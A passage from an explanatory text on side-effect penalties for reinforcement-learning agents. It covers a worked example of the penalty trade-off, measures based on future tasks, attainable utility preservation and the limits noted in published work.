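where d measures how far the actual state s differs from a baseline state s′, such as the state if the agent had done nothing, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a direct route to a goal earns 1 but disturbs three objects, while a longer route disturbs none and earns 0.7 after discounting. If d counts the disturbed objects, the agent prefers the longer route only when β is above 0.1. The penalty puts a price on side effects, and a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

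The result depends on what d measures. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) bases its measure on whether the agent could still carry out other tasks afterwards. An autotelic agent's own goals can serve as these tasks. Gluing the red block to the board would make many of them impossible, so the agent would be penalized. But if none of its goals involves the glass on the table, it can break the glass without penalty, and the more closed its goal space is, the more of the world it can damage in this way.

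Attainable utility preservation restrains the agent without relying on its goals. It penalises actions that, compared with doing nothing, change how well the agent could pursue some other reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single extra reward, learned without human labels, was enough to discourage side effects while the agent still performed competitively on its main task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes as weaknesses that some environments have no way to do nothing and that the penalty can miss effects far from the agent.
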